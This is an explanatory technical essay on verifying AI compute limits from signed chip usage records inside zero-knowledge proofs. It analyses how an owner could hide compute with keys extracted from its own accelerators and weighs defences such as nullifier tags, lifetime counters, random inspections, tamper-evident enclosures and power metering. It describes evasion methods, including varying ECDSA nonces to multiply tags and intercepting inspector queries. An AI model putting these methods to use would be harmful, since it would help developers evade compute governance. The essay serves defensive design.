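### Why doesn't revocation stop an owner from using its own keys?

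An owner that extracts keys from its own chips has no reason to tell anyone, so the manufacturer never lists them as revoked. All 1,629 forged records would then satisfy condition 3, so checking it would not reveal the theft to the verifier.

Waiting for a newer revocation list or rechecking old proofs does not help, because both catch only thefts that the manufacturer eventually discovers.

The zero-knowledge proof also hides evidence that might expose the owner. The forged records are private inputs, so the owner never has to show anyone a forged signature. Even EPID's method of revoking an unidentified chip works only if someone sees a bad signature, and the verifier of a threshold proof sees only the final result.

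Revocation works better when the key reaches people who do not share the owner's interest in secrecy:

| What happened to the key | Who might report it | What the revocation list can do |
|---|---|---|
| An owner extracted it from its own chip and kept it secret | Only an insider | Nothing, unless an insider talks |
| Someone copied it from another company's chip | That company, if it notices the tampering | Stop the copy, but also the genuine chip |
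| Someone sold it to several developers | A buyer, or an investigator posing as one | Stop every buyer from using it |
| Researchers demonstrated the extraction in public | The researchers | Stop that key, though not other keys extracted with the same method |
| Someone stole a provisioning key | The manufacturer, if it detects the theft | Stop every invented chip with one entry |

A single revocation has the largest effect in the last row. Revoking one device certificate prevents a false count of at most 7.8 × 10^21 operations, while revoking a provisioning certificate stops any number of invented chips from being counted.

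The list also makes cheating harder. Without it, somebody could publish a file of 1,629 extracted keys, and developers that had never opened a server could use them to get under the limit. The list would make those keys useless in the next proof that used an updated edition. A dishonest developer would have to extract its own keys or trust a seller to keep them secret. Selling keys would also be risky for an owner that relied on its own extracted keys, because a buyer might report the method and inspectors might then look more closely at that type of chip.

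### Does anonymity hide the theft?

Many systems detect a copied key when the same identity appears in two places. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) proposes a check of this kind for the security keys people use to log in to websites. At each login, the website sends a random challenge. The security key saves a hash of it and returns that hash at the next login. The website accepts each hash only once.

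If an attacker clones the device and logs in, the genuine device has no record of that login. It therefore returns an older hash than the one the website checks for, and its owner gets a warning. To avoid the warning, the attacker would have to guess a 256-bit value. The method works only because the website can link each login to an account and keeps a history for that account.

A verifier of open usage records could do something similar. If two developers both submitted a record from chip 42 for the same quarter, the verifier would see the duplicate serial number and investigate. A zero-knowledge proof hides the serial number. Condition 4 prevents a key from appearing twice within one proof, but it does not detect a key used in two developers' proofs.

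That gap would let a seller sell the same keys to many developers. Suppose thirty developers each have the same fleet and the same excess compute as in the example, and the verifier knows only how many chips each one has. One set of 1,629 stolen keys would bring all thirty under the limit, with each key appearing once in each proof. Together the developers would hide 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

Intel's anonymous signatures had the same problem. *Speculation Attack Against Intel's SGX*, a post about Foreshadow, concludes that one compromised machine was enough to erode trust in the whole SGX ecosystem, because nobody could link a report to the machine that signed it.

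However, a system can hide who signed and still reveal that the same key signed twice. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) presents a credential that gives each user a dispenser of n anonymous login tokens, which refreshes automatically each period. A verifier can always recognise a reused token, but it cannot identify a user who stays within the limit. *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) is a recent scheme of this kind.

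For usage records, n would be 1 and the period would be a quarter. Each chip would contribute one nullifier, a tag derived from its hidden key that repeats if anyone uses the key twice in the same quarter. If thirty developers used the same stolen key in one quarter, their proofs would all contain the same tag. The verifier would detect the reuse without learning the chip's serial number. The chip's tag in the next quarter would look unrelated.

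The rules for this separation would have to allow for two cases in which tags repeat legitimately. If a company sells a chip in February, both the seller and the buyer may hold genuine records from it for the first quarter, and the tags on those records would match. An owner that finds an error and submits a corrected proof would also repeat all 20,000 of its tags. For a related problem, Camenisch and colleagues include a feature they call glitch protection, which preserves the anonymity of basically honest users who occasionally reuse a token.

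A matching tag also does not show which developer has the genuine chip. If somebody copied a key from an honest company's GPU, both the company and the thief would come under suspicion. The company could clear itself by showing inspectors the chip, but the chip would then no longer be anonymous.

Tags do not help against an owner that extracts a key from its own chip and uses it only in its own proofs. The owner replaces the chip's real record with a forged one, so the key appears only once. Even removing anonymity altogether would not reveal the forgery, since the serial number would be on the verifier's list and the signature would be valid. Any remaining evidence would be inside the chip, where the usage counter might still hold the true number.

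## What limits the damage from stolen keys?

If the circuit counts each key once and caps each count, an owner that wants to hide a lot of compute needs many keys. The verifier can try to make stolen keys harder to obtain and reuse, and can inspect the chips for forged records.

### Counting each key once

The circuit enforces the ban on reuse by checking that each device identity key is larger than the one before it, so the owner must enter the records in ascending order of key. The list 17, 42, 42, 90 fails because the second 42 is not larger than the first. Separating the two copies would also fail because one of them would be out of order. Comparing every pair of 20,000 keys would take about 200 million comparisons, but checking a sorted list takes only 19,999. The proof hides the keys, so their order reveals nothing.

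The circuit must also allow only one representation of each key. A key's coordinates wrap around at a prime p, so a circuit whose words can hold values above p might accept both x and x + p as the same coordinate. With p = 1,009, an owner could enter key 42 a second time as 1,051 and pass the comparison. Requiring every coordinate to be below p prevents this.

For enrolled chips, the circuit can compare positions in the enrolment tree instead of keys. But an owner could then use chip 42 twice by enrolling it at positions 7 and 8. Whoever checks changes to the tree should therefore also require its entries to be sorted by device identity key.

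### Tags that reveal reuse between developers

Sorting cannot detect a key that two developers use in separate proofs, so each chip also contributes a tag called a nullifier. It is hard to find a tag that the key's holder cannot vary and that outsiders cannot trace back to the chip.

In Bak, the certificate holder signs a fixed message, the circuit checks the signature against the certified public key, and the tag is a hash of the signature and an index number. Bak avoids hashing the public key because banks and government websites see a person's certificate in normal use and could then compute the tag themselves.

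Bak's proof that nobody can register twice assumes that a key always produces the same signature for the same message. This holds for the RSA signatures in Bak's main example, because a message has only one valid RSA signature of that type under a given key. With ECDSA, the signer picks a number k, and every k gives a different valid signature. Well-behaved software follows the RFC 6979 standard and calculates k from the private key and the message. But the signature check succeeds for any k, so the circuit cannot verify that the signer followed the standard.

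A thief who knows the private key could therefore sign the same message with k = 1, k = 2 and so on to get as many tags as needed. If thirty developers shared a stolen key, each could use a different k, and none of their tags would match, so Bak's method would fail in the case it is needed for. Even without the private key, anyone can turn a valid signature (r, s) into a second one, (r, n − s), so the circuit also has to accept only one of each pair.

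*ZK Secret Santa* (Chystiakov and Riabov, 2025) describes the same attack on a gift-exchange game played on a blockchain. A dishonest player could generate many signatures for one message and take every gift-giver's place. To prevent this, each player publishes a hash of their signature before the anonymous step, which then accepts only signatures that match a published hash. For chips, this would require one list covering all developers, with one entry per key. If each developer kept its own list, two of them could commit to different signatures from the same stolen key.

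Switching to EdDSA, as Chystiakov and Riabov also suggest, would not help. EdDSA is deterministic by design, but a signer who ignores the rules can still choose a different random value, and the verifier cannot detect it. *ERC-7524*, a draft Ethereum standard for digital wallets, notes that checking whether an ECDSA signature was generated deterministically requires putting the private key into the proof.

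*ERC-7524* proposes a new signature scheme to solve this, and Gupta and Gurkan (2022), in *PLUME*, designed one for existing ECDSA keys. The usual construction starts with a curve point B that everyone calculates by hashing the quarter's date. A chip with private key d and public key Q = d·G has the tag

K = d·B.

The chip must also show that the same d produced both K and Q. It picks a random k, computes k·G and k·B, hashes all these points to get a number c, and returns z = k + c·d. The circuit checks that

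z·G = k·G + c·Q and z·B = k·B + c·K.

Changing k changes z but not K, so each key has only one tag per quarter. The point B came from a hash, so nobody knows which multiple of G it is. Anyone who knew the b for which B = b·G could compute the tag as b·Q from the certificate alone.

A second device can also check k by taking part in the signing. In *True2F* (2018), a design for using login tokens that might contain backdoors, the computer checks that the token used the agreed random value. This works because the computer's owner wants to catch a dishonest token. Under a compute limit, the same company owns the chip and the server, so it may have no reason to catch a dishonest chip.

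Tags can also be made from hashes alone, most simply by hashing the chip's public key with the quarter. The key's holder cannot vary this tag, but anyone with a list of public keys can recompute it. Nvidia could hash the keys of three million chips in seconds and, if it saw the tags, recognise every chip in a developer's proof. Nvidia already knows what it sold to whom, so it would learn most about resold chips.

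To stop Nvidia from computing the tags, a registrar (a body that enrols chips for all developers) could give each chip a random secret and store a commitment to it in the enrolment tree. The tag would be a hash of the secret and the quarter. The registrar could still compute it, but two rival states could each supply half of the secret, so neither could recognise a chip alone. If developers chose their own secrets, a stolen key would get a different tag in each proof.

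| Tag | Can the key's holder produce several? | Who can match it to a chip? | Extra cycles per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of an ECDSA signature | Yes, any number | Only the key's holder | 16 million |
| Hash of public key and quarter | No | Anyone with the public key | About 10,000 |
| Hash of registrar's secret and quarter | No, if each chip gets one secret | The registrar | About 10,000 |
| Curve point K with its proof | No | Only the key's holder | About 32 million |

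For a fleet of 20,000 chips, the curve-point tag would add 6.4 × 10^11 cycles per quarter, twice as many as the usage signatures need. The cycle counts are estimates based on Bak's measurements. The chips must also be able to compute the tag, a feature the usage counter's designers could include. Any tag should depend on the device identity key, as the sorted list does.

### Capping each chip's count

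The cap is a chip's peak rate multiplied by its time in service. A chip that entered service on day 60 could have done at most 2.6 × 10^21 operations, a third of the usual cap. The circuit should take the start date from the enrolment list, because a thief can write any date in a forged record.

The peak rate also has to match what the counter counts. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If the counter counts both kinds equally but the cap is based on the 16-bit rate, an honest owner's proof could fail.

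The cap does not prevent false zeros, but the circuit could make them easier to notice by outputting the number of chips whose reported count is below a tenth of their cap. The verifier could then ask why 1,629 chips in an otherwise busy fleet had done nothing. The owner could avoid this by signing counts just above a tenth of the cap, but would then need 1,900 forged records instead of 1,629. The improvement is modest, and an honest owner would sometimes have to explain idle chips.

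### Linking each record to the last one

A counter that resets to zero every quarter doesn't record earlier work. It would be better for the chip to keep a lifetime total and sign it at the start and end of each quarter. The circuit would check that each record starts where the chip's previous record ended, and take the difference as the quarter's count. The previous record is already in the tree that the owner committed to last quarter, so this check takes about 16 hashes per chip, or roughly 1% of the work of checking a signature.

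Suppose chip 42's total is 500 at the start of the first quarter, in units of 10^20 operations, and the chip does 54 more. The owner forges a record that starts and ends at 500. In the second quarter, the genuine counter starts at 554, but the circuit requires a record that starts at 500, so the owner must forge every later record for that chip as well. An owner with 1,629 extracted keys could do this, but could not forge records for one difficult quarter and then go back to honest ones.

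A developer that bought a used chip has no earlier record for it, and neither does one that copied the key from somebody else's chip. To keep a thief from presenting a copied key as a new purchase, the circuit could require a chip's first record in a new fleet to come with a closing record from the seller or an entry from the registrar.

Committing to records every week makes it harder for the owner to plan a forgery. If the owner noticed only in the last week that it would exceed the limit, it could forge a zero that week for all 20,000 chips, but this would hide only 8.5 × 10^24 of the 8.9 × 10^24 excess operations in the example.

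The running total must survive restarts, and nobody should be able to turn it back. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar protection for firmware, in which some devices store a version number in secure memory and will not run older firmware. A usage counter could use the same kind of memory. If the counter fails, an honest owner cannot continue the chain, so the verifier might assume the chip reached its cap for that quarter and require a replacement.

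### Inspecting random chips

Inspectors can look for forgeries by reading the counters of a random sample of chips and comparing them with the committed records.

The owner must commit to all its records before the verifier draws random positions in the tree, because an owner that knew the sample in advance could forge only the records that would not be checked. After the draw, the owner opens the records at those positions and takes the inspectors to the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same order in their design for verifying training, in which an auditor signs off the trainer's committed record before anyone opens the random seed that decides which steps to check.

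If the fleet has N chips, k of them with forged records, and the inspectors check m, the chance of missing every forgery is approximately

(1 − k/N)^m.

If 1,629 of 20,000 records are forged, each chip the inspectors check has a 91.9% chance of having a genuine record. After checking 55 chips, they have a 99% chance of having found at least one forgery. If only one record is forged, they have to check 19,800 chips to reach 99%.

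| Forged records | Operations hidden at 70% utilisation | Share of the limit | Chips to inspect for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 0.005% | 19,800 |
| 10 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 0.05% | About 7,400 |
| 200 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1% | About 450 |
| 1,629 | 8.9 × 10^24 | 8.9% | 55 |
| 18,163 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 99% | 2 |

Sampling works well here because the harm grows with the number of forged records. Inspectors will probably miss one forged record, but it hides only 0.005% of the limit. In a system where one stolen key unlocks a shared secret, a 1-in-20,000 chance of being caught would be no deterrent.

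The verifier can choose the sample size based on the error it will accept. Suppose it wants to be 99% sure of catching an owner that hides 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the limit. The owner may have given its forged chips the most work, so the verifier should assume that they ran at peak speed. Hiding that many operations would then take 129 forged chips, and inspectors would need to check about 700 chips.

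Small frauds are also more likely to be caught the longer they continue. If an owner forges 100 records every quarter and inspectors check 55 chips each time, they have a 24% chance of detecting the fraud in one quarter and a 96% chance over three years. By then, the owner would have hidden 6.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of one quarter's limit. Because the counters keep lifetime totals, a later inspection can also expose an old forgery.

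Inspectors should also pick some chips while walking through the data centre and ask for their records. This reveals chips that the owner left out of the records, whereas starting from the records reveals invented chips and chips that belong to someone else.

The owner may claim that a selected chip has broken or gone missing. If the owner had forged 1,629 records, four or five of 55 randomly chosen chips would have forged records, and the owner would have to explain all of them. The verifier should therefore treat an unavailable chip as a failed check unless the owner reported the fault before the draw.

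Inspectors need a genuine counter reading, but an owner with the extracted key could program the server to intercept their query and return a signed answer that matches the forged record. To prevent this, inspectors would have to connect the chip to their own equipment, which is simple for a plug-in card but harder for modules mounted eight to a board. Random sampling also reveals some confidential information, because the verifier learns the identities and counter readings of the chips it checks. At 55 chips a quarter, this would affect 0.3% of the fleet each quarter.

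Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits Ansari describes, which include short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample hardware, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### Enclosures that reveal tampering

If extracting a key leaves visible damage, inspectors can detect theft even when the counter agrees with the record. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to leave evidence of a break-in, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material, and does not have to be impossible to break into. Ansari also considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to probe thousands of chips individually.

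Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody opened it, which they consider sufficient for verifying past compute use. A tamper-responsive enclosure also detects the intrusion and reacts, for example by deleting the keys or permanently disabling the chip.

One design derives the chip's key from the enclosure. A conductive mesh inside the wall has electrical properties that vary slightly from one enclosure to the next, and the chip measures them whenever it needs the key. Cutting through the mesh changes the measurements, so neither the chip nor the attacker can then produce the key. This design needs no battery, but generating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks. Active sensors can react within milliseconds, but they need power even when the server is unplugged.

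Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that the verifier can investigate any chip that stops sending it. The records would have to come more often than once a quarter for this to work.

Existing enclosures protect small security modules that produce little heat. An AI accelerator can produce up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall, which gives an attacker more openings. A single enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but the owner could then reach 1,629 keys by opening only 23 enclosures of 72 chips each. Petrie and Aarne expect that nation-state attackers could probably break the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

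An enclosure does not protect against a software flaw that reveals keys without anyone touching the chip. In that case, a firmware update can replace the attestation key, but the new key's first record must continue the old running total.

### A second signature from another manufacturer

The circuit could require two signatures on each usage record, one from the accelerator and one from a device with a different manufacturer. An owner would then have to break both products, so a flaw in one manufacturer's whole product line would not be enough. With P-384, the second signature would add 3.2 × 10^11 cycles per quarter.

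A server's main processor would be a poor choice for the second device, given how quickly TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel's processors. The 1,629 chips in the example fill about 204 eight-chip servers, so at 15 minutes per server, one set of equipment could extract all 204 keys in about two days.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card more promising because it carries data between servers and can read the accelerator's memory. Owners can also buy it from a different company. Amazon, for example, replaces the network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks with its own. The module that manages a server's power and security is easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

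The second device would need to compare the reported count with its own observations, such as when the accelerator was exchanging data. If it signed every record that carried a valid accelerator signature, an owner with an extracted key could send it forged records and collect genuine second signatures.

Having two manufacturers helps only if the verifier believes they are independent. If both are in the same country, its government could pressure both.

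### Power and network records

Ansari considers power monitoring suitable for coarse detection but notes that it cannot distinguish AI training from other intensive computing. This limitation matters less when measuring total compute, which includes all the work the chips do.

Electricity meters are much more useful when the verifier compares their readings with the records for each server. An 8% shortfall across the whole fleet might look normal, but if the owner reports zeros for eight chips in a server that draws full power, the mismatch is obvious. If a meter could confirm each chip's count to within 20%, each forged record could hide only a fifth of an average chip's work, and the owner would need 8,143 keys instead of 1,629.

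The circuit could make this comparison without revealing the counts. Each server's meter would sign its readings, and the circuit would check that the server's counts were high enough for the energy it used. The verifier would have to own or seal the meters, because otherwise the server's owner could cheat by forging readings.

Network records would help detect a large hidden training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer that makes every commitment itself can invent a consistent set of records for computations that never took place. Their design places the auditor's devices on the cables between servers, and these devices could also show that racks with zero counts were exchanging data continuously.

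The auditor's devices would miss work that stays inside one server, including traffic between its eight accelerators. An owner could use forged records to hide thousands of such small jobs, which would count towards the fleet's total. But to combine the chips in one large training run, the owner would have to send data between servers, where the devices could record it.
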